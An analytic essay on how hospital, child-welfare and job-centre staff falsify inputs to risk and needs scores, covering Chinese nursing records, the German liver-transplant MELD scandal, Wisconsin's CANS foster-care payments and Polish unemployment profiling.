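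The clearest recent example of staff falsifying a score because they disagreed with what it would lead to comes from China. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a large hospital in Zhejiang province. Nurses there needed a doctor's order to restrain a patient, and doctors would give one only if the patient's risk score was fairly high. One nurse said that they might score a patient higher than they should to make sure of getting the order. The same nurse said that when an order expired, staff sometimes recorded the restraints as stopped but kept them on for the patient's safety, without asking the doctor to renew the order.

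Other false entries at this hospital had little to do with safety. When the ward was busy and a patient seemed fine, a nurse might fill in an hourly observation from the entries for other hours. Another nurse described recording everyone in eight rooms as lying on their left side at 10 o'clock and on their right side at 12. Nurses also changed scores on the Braden scale, where a lower score means a higher risk of pressure sores. The hospital could charge a high-risk fee only for scores of 18 or below, so nurses sometimes entered 18 for patients who should have scored higher. The record doesn't show whether a nurse changed a score for the fee or for the patient's safety.

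Some of the nurses saw how their records could mislead other people. One imagined recording that a patient was wearing a restraint mitt when the patient wasn't, and the patient then pulling out a tube. Whoever investigated would conclude that the mitt hadn't worked. Another pointed out that a model for predicting pressure sores would depend on records of how often nurses turned their patients, which some of the nurses were inventing.

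The evidence comes from 12 people at one hospital, some of whom the researchers chose because they worked on its information systems, so it can't show how common this is elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also warn that the nurses may have played down what they did.

Wang and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to the nurses who inflated risk scores or left restraints on, since they meant to protect patients and took on extra responsibility to do it. But a patient in restraints may want nothing more than to get out of them, whereas a patient who wants an expensive treatment usually gains from a doctor's lie to an insurer and may even have asked for it. The risk score and the doctor's order exist partly to stop staff from restraining people without good reason. If a nurse inflates the score, the patient loses that protection, and the record still shows that the hospital followed the rule.

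## Falsified records on German liver transplant waiting lists

Doctors at several German hospitals moved their patients up the waiting list for donated livers by entering false data, often reporting kidney dialysis that had never taken place. The public found out in 2012. A false entry on such a list helps the patient it describes and pushes someone else back, whereas the nurses in Zhejiang who inflated a restraint score disadvantaged their own patient.

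### How the MELD score ranks patients

Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands, allocates donated organs for eight European countries, including Germany. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2017) described the procedure in its ruling on the scandal. For each donated liver, Eurotransplant lists the suitable patients. Those in immediate danger of death and those who need more than one organ come first. A score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) determines the order of the rest. Eurotransplant must offer the liver to the patient at the top, even if it is certain that someone further down needs it more urgently.

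MELD estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months. A patient who scores 6 has a 1% risk, and one who scores 40, the maximum, has a 98% risk. The score depends on three blood values: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver removes; INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots; and creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The classic formula is:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

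Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, so doubling a blood value adds a fixed number of points (6.6 for creatinine). Researchers derived the formula from records of earlier patients' outcomes, so MELD is a trained model, though a very simple one.

The rule about dialysis was added later. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so failing kidneys could look healthy in a blood test. If a patient has had dialysis twice in the week before the test, the formula therefore uses a creatinine value of 4.0 mg/dl, the highest it allows, whatever the laboratory measured.

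Suppose a patient has a bilirubin of 3 mg/dl, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl, and the hospital falsely reports two sessions of dialysis:

| Part of the score | Honest report | False report of dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 3.78 × ln(3) = 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR | 11.2 × ln(1.8) = 6.58 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine | 9.57 × ln(1.0) = 0 | 9.57 × ln(4.0) = 13.27 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
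| MELD, rounded | 17 | 30 |

The patient overtakes everyone on the list who scores between 18 and 29. The lie helps most when the patient's kidneys are healthy. It would add only about 3 points for a patient whose creatinine was already 3.0. Unlike the insurers' 3 cm rule for tumours, there is no fixed cut-off to reach, so how much the extra points help depends on who else is waiting.

### What the inspectors found

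Rehsmann (2023), in *A revealing scandal*, traces the discovery to an anonymous call to the foundation that coordinates organ donation in Germany. Inspectors went to the university hospital in Göttingen and found falsified records in 75% of the cases they examined. Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, recalls that rumours of manipulation had already circulated at the German transplant society's annual meetings for a year or two.

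The inspectors then visited all 24 German liver transplant programmes. They checked the records of 1,180 recipients, mostly from 2010 and 2011, when German hospitals transplanted 2,303 livers from dead donors. These figures come from the government's answer to questions from Green MPs, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014). At 20 programmes the inspectors found no sign of systematic or deliberate false reports. They found serious violations at the other four, in Göttingen, Leipzig and Münster and at the rechts der Isar hospital in Munich.

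In Leipzig, inspectors objected to 72 cases, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2013*, the annual report of Saxony's medical chamber, the Sächsische Landesärztekammer. In 38 cases the hospital had reported dialysis that demonstrably hadn't happened. In the other 34, doctors had manipulated data about patients with tumours, or about alcoholics who hadn't abstained for as long as the rules required. The chamber also describes doctors understating how far cancers had advanced, and cases in which someone had added urine to a blood sample to raise its creatinine level, which the laboratory would then have reported accurately.

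False dialysis reports were fairly easy to check. Eurotransplant's data showed which patients had normal creatinine despite supposedly being on dialysis, and inspectors could then ask for treatment logs and bills. Other reports were disputed rather than plainly false. The Münster center had used a liver-support treatment called MARS and reported it as dialysis, which the inspectors accepted only if the patient's kidneys were also impaired. They had already accepted a similar treatment in Munich, and by the time they noticed the inconsistency, it was too late to change their report.

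Doctors can also raise a patient's score without reporting anything untrue. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that delaying treatment for failing kidneys may be in a patient's interest, because kidney failure greatly improves the chance of a transplant. They considered this ethically "slippery", but Rehsmann describes such tinkering as a normal part of transplant medicine.

The 20 clean results don't prove that the other programmes were honest. The inspectors began with samples and extended them if they found repeated violations, so they checked every transplant in Rostock but only 10% in Berlin. Visits averaged about six hours. According to the MPs' questions, outside experts commissioned by the Göttingen hospital thought the inspections were inadequate.

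### The fall in donations

After the scandal, the number of deceased organ donors fell by 16.3% in 2013, to its lowest level since the 1990s. The Saxon chamber blamed the manipulation "without any doubt". DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* gives 459 donors for the first half of 2013, compared with 548 to 667 in the same months of earlier years.

The cause of the drop in donations is less certain than the chamber suggests. Verrel (2020), in *Manipulation of medical patient data in organ transplantation as attempted homicide?*, also attributes a sharp drop to the scandal, but points out that donations were already falling. Rehsmann mentions a minority view that the main problem was hospital staff who were sceptical about transplantation or didn't support it.

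If the scandal caused even part of the drop, though, it may have done more damage than the false reports themselves, because a false report changes which patient gets a liver, while losing a donor leaves one fewer liver to transplant.

### Why the courts acquitted the surgeon

Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with 11 counts of attempted manslaughter, and with three counts of bodily harm resulting in death for transplants they considered medically unnecessary. DW's *Organ transplant doctor acquitted* (2015) reports that they asked for eight years in prison and a permanent ban from practising medicine. A Göttingen court acquitted the surgeon of all charges in May 2015. The prosecutors appealed on eight of the attempted manslaughter counts, and the BGH upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

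Two of the eight counts concerned a rule about alcohol. The German Medical Association, which writes the waiting list rules, barred hospitals from listing patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis until they had abstained for six months. The surgeon listed two women who hadn't abstained that long and would have died within days without a transplant. The BGH found no medical justification for such a strict exclusion and held that breaking the rule couldn't make the surgeon guilty of attempted manslaughter.

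In the other six cases, the surgeon had arranged for Eurotransplant to receive false reports of dialysis. The court's main argument here was about what he knew:

- A patient who is overtaken and then dies has died of liver disease. The surgeon's contribution is that the patient didn't get a particular liver.
- That counts as killing only if the patient would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver.
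- Nobody could show this. Between 5% and 10% of patients die during a liver transplant or soon afterwards, the liver might not have been suitable, and the patient's hospital might not have been able to operate that day.
- A charge of attempted manslaughter doesn't require a death, but it does require intent. The surgeon would have had to believe that the liver would almost certainly prolong a stranger's life, and an expert who knew these risks had no reason to be so sure.

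The BGH also accepted that he could reasonably have trusted the patients he overtook to get another offer soon. Expert witnesses confirmed that patients with high MELD scores received more offers than they needed. In five of the six cases, the patient who should have been first in line later had a successful transplant. The sixth patient died without a transplant, after nine offers of other livers.

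Although the surgeon was acquitted, the Göttingen judges openly criticised his moral position, according to DRZE. Transplant law at the time didn't make it a crime to misreport a patient's condition, and the BGH held that even the fines in the law didn't apply to him. Parliament closed this gap in 2013, and doctors who deliberately misreport a patient's health to give them an advantage on the waiting list now face up to two years in prison. The surgeon had spent 11 months in custody, and in 2019 a court awarded him about €1.2 million in damages, mostly for a job in Jordan that he had been unable to take up (DW's *Doctor acquitted in transplant scandal gets €1 million* (2019)).

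### Loyalty, prestige and money

The courts concluded that the surgeon in the Göttingen case had acted to help his patients, all of whom urgently needed a liver. They found no sign that he had taken improper payments from patients or anyone else, and they did not find that he had mainly wanted to raise his already high number of transplants and improve his reputation. Rehsmann writes that the case showed a link between high transplant numbers and financial incentives, but doesn't go into detail.

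Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, also doubts that money was a major reason, since the payments for a transplant barely cover its cost. He thinks the most important cause was the shortage of organs, which puts great pressure on doctors who look after dying patients every day. Zeier works in transplant medicine and worries about its reputation, so he may be inclined to judge the doctors charitably. But he acknowledges that larger programmes are more cost-effective and attract more research funding, which gives the hospital a reason to want more transplants even if the surgeon earns nothing extra.

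A surgeon who directed the transplant clinic at another of the hospitals involved was more critical of his colleagues. The hospital had suspended him, then cleared and reinstated him. He told Rehsmann that "vanity played a big part in these manipulations." He said management had pushed for more operations, and that liver transplants rose from 47 a year to 85. Surgeons won recognition for how many transplants they did rather than for how many patients survived.

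Some of the cases are hard to explain as loyalty to patients. The Saxon chamber reports that doctors gave livers to people whose cancer was too advanced for a transplant to help, and to others who didn't need one yet. Those patients faced the risks of major surgery for little or no benefit. According to the courts' findings, this was not true of the Göttingen patients, so the same false entry could be well-meaning at one hospital and not at another.

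Some doctors also had reasonable objections to the rules. MELD predicts who will die without a transplant, not who will benefit most from one. Zeier points out that patients with better prospects have to wait, and many become sicker while they do. The BGH also heard evidence that the measurements were unreliable. Differences between laboratories' INR tests typically changed a patient's score by 3 to 5 points, and sometimes by up to 12. People with little muscle have lower creatinine, so the score tends to underestimate how ill women and bedridden patients are. Among female liver candidates, 65% scored 2 or 3 points too low.

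### The patients who were overtaken

Lying to an insurer about a needed scan usually takes a little money from a very large number of people, but a doctor who lies to Eurotransplant takes a liver that would otherwise go to one other person. Heath's test is whether a doctor could justify an inflated bill to the one patient who must pay it. In the transplant case, the surgeon would have to justify the invented dialysis to a real person, the patient next in line.

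According to the BGH, the surgeon didn't know whether the patients he bypassed needed a liver more urgently than his own patient, less urgently or about as much. He saw only his own patients, whereas Eurotransplant had data on everyone. He therefore couldn't reasonably justify the false report by saying that his patient was in greater danger. The score's flaws don't do much to justify it either, because they also affect the other patients on the list. Falsely reporting dialysis is also a poor way to correct those flaws. A woman whose score is 3 points too low has a real grievance, but an extra 13 points would put her ahead of many people who are sicker than she is.

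The court had evidence that most of the overtaken patients got another liver, but this doesn't show that nobody lost out. Between 400 and 500 people on the liver waiting list were dying each year without a timely offer, although some of them were beyond saving. If patients near the top get plenty of offers, the shortage probably falls mostly on people further down. A patient who jumps the queue takes one liver, the patient they overtook takes another, and eventually someone dies because they don't get one in time. Nobody can tell who that person was, which makes a conviction for killing very difficult.

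Breaking the alcohol rule is easier to defend. It got two dying women onto a list from which, in the BGH's view, the rule had no medical reason to exclude them. Other patients could still lose a liver as a result, but if the hospital reported everything else truthfully, the women would only go ahead of people with lower scores. (In fact, someone had also reported false dialysis for one of them and a false bilirubin value for the other, but the court couldn't establish that the surgeon knew.)

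If every hospital falsely reported that its patients were on dialysis, most patients' creatinine would count as 4.0 and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the other two blood values. Nobody would gain much, and Eurotransplant could no longer identify the patients whose kidneys really were failing.

### Exception points and the score today

Official exceptions exist for patients whose MELD score understates their need for a transplant. Someone with liver cancer, for example, may have fairly good blood values while the tumour grows until a transplant can no longer help. Such patients can get extra points through a *standard exception* if they have one tumour 2 to 5 cm across, or up to three smaller than 3 cm. For rarer problems, a hospital can request a non-standard exception for the individual patient. Since 2015 doctors have also been able to request an exception to the alcohol rule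 in urgent cases, though Rehsmann objects that this takes paperwork and time the hospital and the patient may not have.

Hospitals also had some discretion at the time of the scandal. After an average of 7.4 refusals, Eurotransplant stopped following the list for a liver and offered it to individual hospitals, which chose a suitable patient. Almost 35% of livers in Germany were allocated this way between October 2008 and October 2011. A doctor who thought the score was wrong about a patient could therefore sometimes act on that openly, although usually with a liver that other hospitals had turned down.

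These exceptions also create incentives. Rehsmann describes doctors planning cancer treatment to keep tumours within the limits for extra points, because a patient loses points if a tumour shrinks too much or grows too large. In the United States, officials have repeatedly reduced the advantage that exception points give liver cancer patients, who were getting transplants more easily than other people on the list. These reductions suggest that the original exceptions were too generous, but they aren't evidence that doctors lied to get them.

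The Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* covers the latest inspections, which included 289 recipients at 13 liver programmes, mostly from 2019 to 2021. The inspectors found no manipulation of the data that determine who gets a liver, but they found problems with some requests for standard exceptions, and serious failures to check whether patients had stopped drinking or to hold the required meetings before listing them. One programme's breaches looked systematic. The report gives no count of faulty exception requests, so it is weak evidence that doctors overuse them.

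Falsifying records has become harder as well as riskier. A committee now decides whom to list, and Zeier says that at most hospitals transplant coordinators enter the data, because treating doctors no longer have access to Eurotransplant's database. These changes came in alongside the new criminal offence and regular inspections, so it is unclear how much the exceptions contributed to the apparent decline in false reports.

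The classic formula is no longer the standard everywhere. The United States switched in 2023 to MELD 3.0, which adds sodium, albumin (a protein made by the liver) and the patient's sex. Researchers have also developed ReMELD-Na, which adds sodium, for Eurotransplant's patients. The German Medical Association revised its rules on calculating MELD in September 2023, but its inspection report doesn't specify whether ReMELD-Na has replaced the classic formula in Germany.

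A better formula doesn't necessarily make lying less effective. MELD 3.0 counts a patient on dialysis as having a creatinine of 3.0 instead of 4.0, but it also gives creatinine more weight. For a man with the three blood values from the earlier example and normal sodium and albumin, falsely reporting dialysis would still raise the score from 16 to 29.

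## Foster children's needs scores in a US agency

Caseworkers at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin sometimes enter false ratings of foster children's needs, often so that the state will pay the foster parents more. The score affects what treatment the child gets, what kind of home the child lives in and how much money the foster parents receive. A caseworker who changes the score to influence one of these may change the other two as well, whereas a false report of dialysis on the liver waiting list affected only who would get the next liver.

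Most of what is known about this comes from Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year study of a private, non-profit agency that works under contract to the state. Saxena sat in on 80 meetings about children's cases and interviewed 20 staff members. An earlier paper, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues' *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), covers eight months at what seems to be the same agency and gives more figures. The job titles and quotations suggest that both papers use the same 20 interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

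### From discussing needs to setting payments

The score comes from the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. Its 104 items cover topics such as trauma, behaviour, school and family relationships. Its designers wanted to give everyone involved in a child's case a shared way to talk about the child's needs, and didn't intend it to predict anything.

Wisconsin gave it more to do. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Summary of proposed rule* lists eight uses for CANS, from communicating about a child's needs to working out extra payments. Saxena and Guha concentrate on three of these:

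- CANS recommends mental health services for the child.
- It recommends a level of foster care from 1 to 5. Foster parents at the higher levels have more training and can look after children with greater needs.
- It sets the extra money that foster parents receive on top of a basic rate.

A caseworker completes the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival in a new home and repeats it every six months. Wisconsin's foster care rules, in the same chapter of the Administrative Code as *DCF 56.14 Foster parent training* (2025), explain how the ratings determine a payment. The caseworker rates each need from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evidence of a need, 1 means a history of it or a concern about it, 2 means a moderate need and 3 an intensive one. Only needs rated 2 or 3 earn points, but a child with few strengths earns points for that too. The state multiplies the total by a fixed dollar amount.

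The CANS payment calculation uses a fixed scoring rule, unlike trained models such as Allegheny County's screening tool in Pennsylvania, although Saxena and Guha call CANS an algorithm that predicts outcomes. If a caseworker changes the rating on any item from 1 to 2, the foster parents get more money, even though the difference between "a concern" and "a moderate need" is partly a matter of opinion.

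According to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026), the basic rate for a child aged 5 to 11 is $495 a month in most foster homes. Additional payments can bring the monthly total to $2,000, so up to three quarters of what a family receives may depend on how staff judge the child's needs.

### Why caseworkers change the scores

One reason caseworkers inflate a child's score is to save the child from having to move. The agency has too few good foster homes, and children who move repeatedly tend to do worse, partly because they can't form lasting relationships with the adults who look after them. A supervisor with 30 years' experience had seen foster parents give notice because they could no longer afford to support a child. If a higher score would increase their payment enough for them to keep fostering, a caseworker who inflates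 it is acting mainly for the child. In this case the agency's interests are the same as the child's, since it must report how stable its placements are and a move makes more work for its staff.

Caseworkers also raise scores because they think the state pays too little for almost any child. Eighteen of the 20 people Saxena and colleagues interviewed thought the basic rate was low, and the state acknowledges in its brochure that raising a child costs more than the rate provides. These caseworkers also mean well, but their main objection is to the state's budget. An honest assessment might describe the child accurately and still lead to a payment they think is unfair.

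The six-monthly reassessment makes this worse, because a child who recovers gets a lower score and the foster parents get less money. One supervisor complained that people who took a child to therapy and activities were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

In the most sympathetic example, a permanency consultant, whose job is to help find children a lasting home, described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays with what the consultant called manic depression. One of the foster parents then had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so an honest assessment in the autumn would show a child who was doing fine. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," the consultant told Saxena and Guha. Under the state's rating scale, a caseworker could truthfully record a history of the problem, but that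 would be a 1 and earn nothing. Raising the score early resembles what the oncologist near New Haven did in reporting a fall in white blood cells before it had happened. The score is false when entered, but it may describe the child's year better than the true one would.

Caseworkers sometimes change a score because no suitable place is free. If CANS recommends a Level 4 foster home or a residential care centre and none has room, staff alter the ratings until the recommendation matches a place that is available. The caseworker may agree with the model about what the child needs, and overrule it only because the recommendation is impossible to follow. The motive is mixed, since the child needs somewhere to sleep that night, but the false score mainly makes the paperwork consistent with a placement already forced by the shortage.

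The state lets agencies depart openly from the recommended level. According to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, an agency can place a child in a foster home certified for a lower level of need if it grants an exception and records what extra support the child will get. It isn't clear why staff would change the score instead, but it may be because an exception takes more writing and commits the agency to providing that support.

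The last reason is pressure from foster parents. A supervisor said that some who had received $1,500 a month for one child would demand the same for the next. Staff thought that most foster parents did their best, but that a few took in several children and ran foster care like a business. Another supervisor said people were using CANS to "barter off children". A caseworker who gives in may be afraid that the child will lose a home, or may just want to end an argument, so this is the least clearly well-meaning of the five motives. Nobody interviewed the foster parents for either paper, and they might describe these negotiations differently.

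In some cases, the false information probably comes from the foster parents. Caseworkers are supposed to gather information from the child, the family and others involved in the case, but 14 of the 20 interviewees said that high caseloads left time to speak only to the foster parents, who gain from a high score. If the foster parents exaggerate and the caseworker believes them, the score is too high even though the caseworker has not knowingly entered anything false.

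The interviews leave little doubt that staff falsify scores, since 18 of the 20 people interviewed recognised that it happened. The interviews don't show how often it happens. Only two of the 20 were case managers, the frontline staff who deal with families directly, which means many of the others were describing what their colleagues did. Neither paper compares a sample of scores with independent assessments of the same children.

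### How new caseworkers learn

Staff at the Wisconsin agency pass on their knowledge of how to game CANS, whereas most of the doctors who told researchers about deceiving insurers seem to have worked out for themselves what to write. Half of the people Saxena and colleagues interviewed said that new caseworkers learned to game CANS from their colleagues and from experience. Saxena and Guha add that newcomers learn from experienced caseworkers how to get a higher payment "without raising any red flags".

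The agency trains and certifies all its caseworkers to use CANS, but not to deal with the conflicts it creates, such as what to do when an honest score might deprive a child of a home. Caseworkers instead get advice that works from their colleagues.

Whether false scores help children depends heavily on the judgement of the people who enter them, many of whom are new. Saxena and Guha cite research suggesting that caseworkers take about two years to learn the job. Most case managers leave within two years. An experienced colleague may know which child is heading for a crisis and which foster parents are bluffing about giving notice. Newcomers can be taught which ratings to raise much more easily than they can be taught to make these judgements.

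### What the changed scores do

Wisconsin's policymakers expected CANS to save money over time because good care would reduce children's needs, which would lower payments. The agency's data specialists showed Saxena and Guha several cases in which the payment kept rising instead because people were gaming the score.

A rising score also suggests that the child is getting worse. Staff use CANS to track children's mental health, and the trend can influence where a child lives. A clinical therapist at the agency described people entering the data, looking for improvement and making a decision if there was none. The therapist worried that even honest scores could mislead them, since children often behave worse for a while when they start to confront a trauma in therapy. Inflated scores could mislead people in the same way, so a caseworker who raises a score to protect a placement may make it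 look as if the placement is failing.

Raising scores also puts children in services they don't need, a problem that 12 of the 20 interviewees recognised. A case manager described children going into therapy after foster parents had exaggerated their behaviour to get more money. The therapist asks why the child is so sad, "and the kid is like.. 'I'm not sad.'" The agency has to pay for these sessions, and Saxena and colleagues point out that the sessions can harm children, who repeatedly hear that something is wrong with them. If therapists are scarce, other children presumably wait longer for appointments.

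When staff lower a score to fit an available place, a child with severe needs may end up in a group home or foster home that can't cope with them. The main cause is the shortage of places, and scoring the child honestly wouldn't create a bed in a residential centre. But it would at least show that the child was in the wrong place. When the score is lowered, nobody has to explain what extra support the home will get, the foster parents are paid less to care for a more difficult child, and officials who use the scores to plan new places will underestimate how many they need.

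Some scores in the agency's records are therefore too high and others too low, so officials can't correct them by taking a few points off every score. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees had serious doubts about using the agency's data to build algorithms, partly because families often don't trust caseworkers enough to tell them the truth.

The scores wouldn't be accurate even if everyone tried to be honest. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS that found therapists were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental health needs. Therapists are trained to notice these needs, but they also get paid for treating them, whereas a caseworker who records a need has to arrange the appointments. Some of the deliberate inflation may make up for needs that caseworkers missed, but only by luck, because caseworkers raise scores according to how much money a placement needs.

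### Repair or gaming

Saxena and Guha prefer to call what caseworkers do *repair work*, a term from research on how people keep broken technology going. In their view, CANS disrupted decisions that caseworkers used to make sensibly, and caseworkers now also have to make it work for families. The agency's programme director agreed that staff bend CANS to help people, but said, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm." The director regarded CANS as a kind of policy, and thought caseworkers were there to fill the gaps in contradictory policies. Lipsky said much the same about officials' discretion decades earlier. Eight of the 20 interviewees saw nothing unethical in the resulting decisions.

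The idea of repair explains the cause of the false scores well. The state tied foster parents' income to a child's symptoms, set a basic rate that doesn't cover the cost of raising a child, and told caseworkers to recommend homes that often don't exist. It would be unfair to treat the false scores that resulted as ordinary dishonesty.

"Repair" describes the results less well. A repair should leave the system working, but raising a score to fix the payment damages the treatment plan and the record of the child's progress. The child with the yearly crisis is probably the best case for calling it repair, because the extra care is real and has to be paid for. Even then, a score showing severe illness in October could send the child to treatment at the wrong time. A caseworker who raises a score to match a foster parent's "standard rate" for a child who needs much less doesn't seem to be repairing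 anything.

The money doesn't reliably go to the right people either. The supervisor who praised the most committed foster parents said they were getting half as much as some others, when they should be among the best paid if caseworkers were quietly correcting the formula's unfairness. Foster parents who threaten to leave probably do better than those who don't complain. Lipsky warned about this kind of favouritism, but here the official may be responding to pressure from a client rather than to a personal preference.

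Caseworkers could also get more money for some families without falsifying the child's ratings. Wisconsin allows an *exceptional payment* on top of the score-based one, for purposes that include keeping a child in a foster home instead of somewhere more restrictive. This could plausibly cover the foster parent who has to stop work during the holidays, but it wouldn't fix a basic rate that is too low for everyone.

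A supervisor told Saxena and colleagues that staff could request an exceptional payment instead of manipulating CANS, but were unlikely to think of it until they were filling in an assessment due the next day. The agency also judges caseworkers partly on whether they submit their assessments on time, and requesting the payment takes longer in the state's software. According to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Foster Care Rate* (2021), a guide for caseworkers, the points from CANS appear on the payment screen automatically, but for an exceptional payment the caseworker has to tick the right categories, enter the amounts and sometimes write a justification. A supervisor then has to approve the payment.

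### A tool with less reason to cheat

The agency also uses a tool of its own called 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients". It is based on *trauma-informed care*, an approach that asks what has happened to a child as well as how the child is behaving. Staff discuss each case as a team and score it in seven areas:

- what trauma the child has experienced
- how it has affected the child
- whether the adults caring for the child understand this
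- how well the child copes with triggers and strong emotions
- the child's relationships
- the child's sense of identity and purpose
- how much support the adults have

The team uses 7ei to decide what to do next and to see how the case changes over time, but it doesn't recommend a home or calculate a payment. If the child's ability to cope gets worse, for example, the supervisor arranges a consultation with a clinical specialist and the team agrees on a plan. Staff can also record the yearly crisis that CANS misses, because the discussion covers what triggers a child's distress and isn't limited to the past month.

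The agency's leaders chose not to combine the seven scores into one number. They told Saxena and colleagues that people are more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single metric. The way staff use 7ei probably discourages false entries too, because several people who know the case agree on the scores together, one trained person runs the meeting, and the agency keeps the team's notes with the numbers.

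Most of the staff liked 7ei. Seventeen of the 20 appreciated the open discussion, although 11 said that it added to an already heavy workload. A separate study reportedly found that children whose teams used 7ei had more stable placements and were more likely to find a permanent home. Staff often mentioned this study, but only the programme director could find it. The agency had introduced 7ei along with extensive training, specialist supervision and regular team meetings, so the tool may account for only part of these results.

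Neither paper reports anyone gaming 7ei, which isn't surprising because no money depends on it. That makes the comparison with CANS a little unfair. Somebody still has to decide how much to pay foster parents, and that decision is based on CANS, which the agency must use by law. If Wisconsin paid more for children who scored badly on coping with their emotions, caseworkers would soon face the same pressure to lower that score.

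The most important factor seems to be whether a description of the child also sets the payment. One permanency consultant who hated CANS said it "should not be tied to money". A higher basic rate would remove some of the pressure to enter false scores, and so would a separate payment for costs such as time off work, provided it was as easy to request as a change of score. In Wisconsin, the supplemental rate still depends on the needs a caseworker identifies in the assessment, according to the state's June 2026 brochure for foster parents.

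## Scoring the unemployed in Polish job centres

Caseworkers in Wisconsin could openly ask for an extra payment, but asking took longer than changing a child's score. Counsellors in Poland's job centres had an official override in the same software that produced the score, but they hardly used it. They could also greatly influence the score before it appeared, because they decided how to record what people told them.

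From 2014 to 2019, every job centre in Poland had to use scoring software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or *profiles*, which determined what help they could get. Most of the evidence comes from Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, sociologists at the University of Warsaw. They interviewed and later surveyed staff, and studied the scoring rules after a campaign group won access to them in court.

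### How the tool scored people

The tool had 24 questions. The software answered eight using recorded details such as the person's age, education, disability and time out of work. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the counsellor asked open questions but had to tick answers from a fixed list on the screen. The labour ministry advised counsellors not to show the list to unemployed people, because it feared they would lie to get services they weren't entitled to.

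Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. The points counted towards one of two hidden scores, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, which the software combined to choose a profile. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, people with up to 22 points went into the first profile, those with 23 to 59 into the second, and those with 60 or more into the third. These are some of the answers that counsellors entered:

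| Question | Answer worth 0 points | Answer worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Why have you registered? | To get help finding work | To get health insurance (4) |
| Do you expect to find work soon? | I have a good chance on my own | The job centre should find me work (7) |
| Would you take a job at the minimum wage? | Yes | I would rather stay out of work (7) |
| What makes you want to work, apart from the income? | Keeping active | Nothing, not even the income (8) |
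| When could you start? | Immediately | I can't tell (8) |

The answers in the right-hand column add up to 34 points, and the second profile spans only 37 points. A person's profile could therefore depend heavily on how a counsellor understood a few remarks about motivation.

People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of programmes, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the first were supposed to need little more than job offers. Those in the third couldn't use any of the regular programmes. The law provided some alternatives for them, but few job centres offered any. Between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year were in this position.

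The third profile had one advantage. Registering as unemployed in Poland gives people free health insurance, and those in the third profile could keep it without having to look for work. Someone who was too ill to work, or didn't want a job, might have preferred that profile.

The tool was a fixed scoring rule. Civil servants and job centre staff wrote most of it, and a statistician later adjusted it. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), found that the ministry first decided roughly what share of people should fall into each profile, then set the boundaries to match. It also adjusted the points to make the answers look more consistent, not to reflect anyone's chances of finding work. A person who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, while someone who had been out of work for between one and two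 years got only 2. Nobody properly tested whether the scores measured what they were supposed to, so a counsellor who thought the tool had put someone in the wrong profile could easily have been right.

### The official override

A counsellor who disagreed with the result could change the profile, but had to type a justification. The software also showed a warning that it recorded all such changes. In the early months, 49.3% of counsellors used this option at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of profiles. Almost a third of job centres didn't change any.

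Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance to the time it took to write a justification and the fact that the ministry could check it. Time was short, with 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014. The ministry's handbook also presented the override partly as a defence against dishonest clients, saying that counsellors could change the profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers.

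The ministry nevertheless took the small number of changes as a sign that the tool worked. Its reports proposed relying on counsellors' intuition and treating each change as a sign that the tool had misjudged someone, although they also acknowledged that staff avoided making changes. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage changes by adding a list of ready-made justifications. Changes probably became more common after that, but they stayed below 4%.

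In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor at each of 190 job centres, and asked how often they corrected a profile that seemed wrong:

| How often they corrected it | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the ministry's figures unless counsellors seldom thought the result was wrong. If they corrected about half of the results they disagreed with, and changed fewer than 4% of all profiles, they disagreed with at most about 8%. That is a surprisingly low share for such a badly constructed tool. Counsellors may have exaggerated how often they overruled it, or may not have had time to form their own opinion. Some may also have chosen answers that produced the profile they wanted, which left them nothing to correct.

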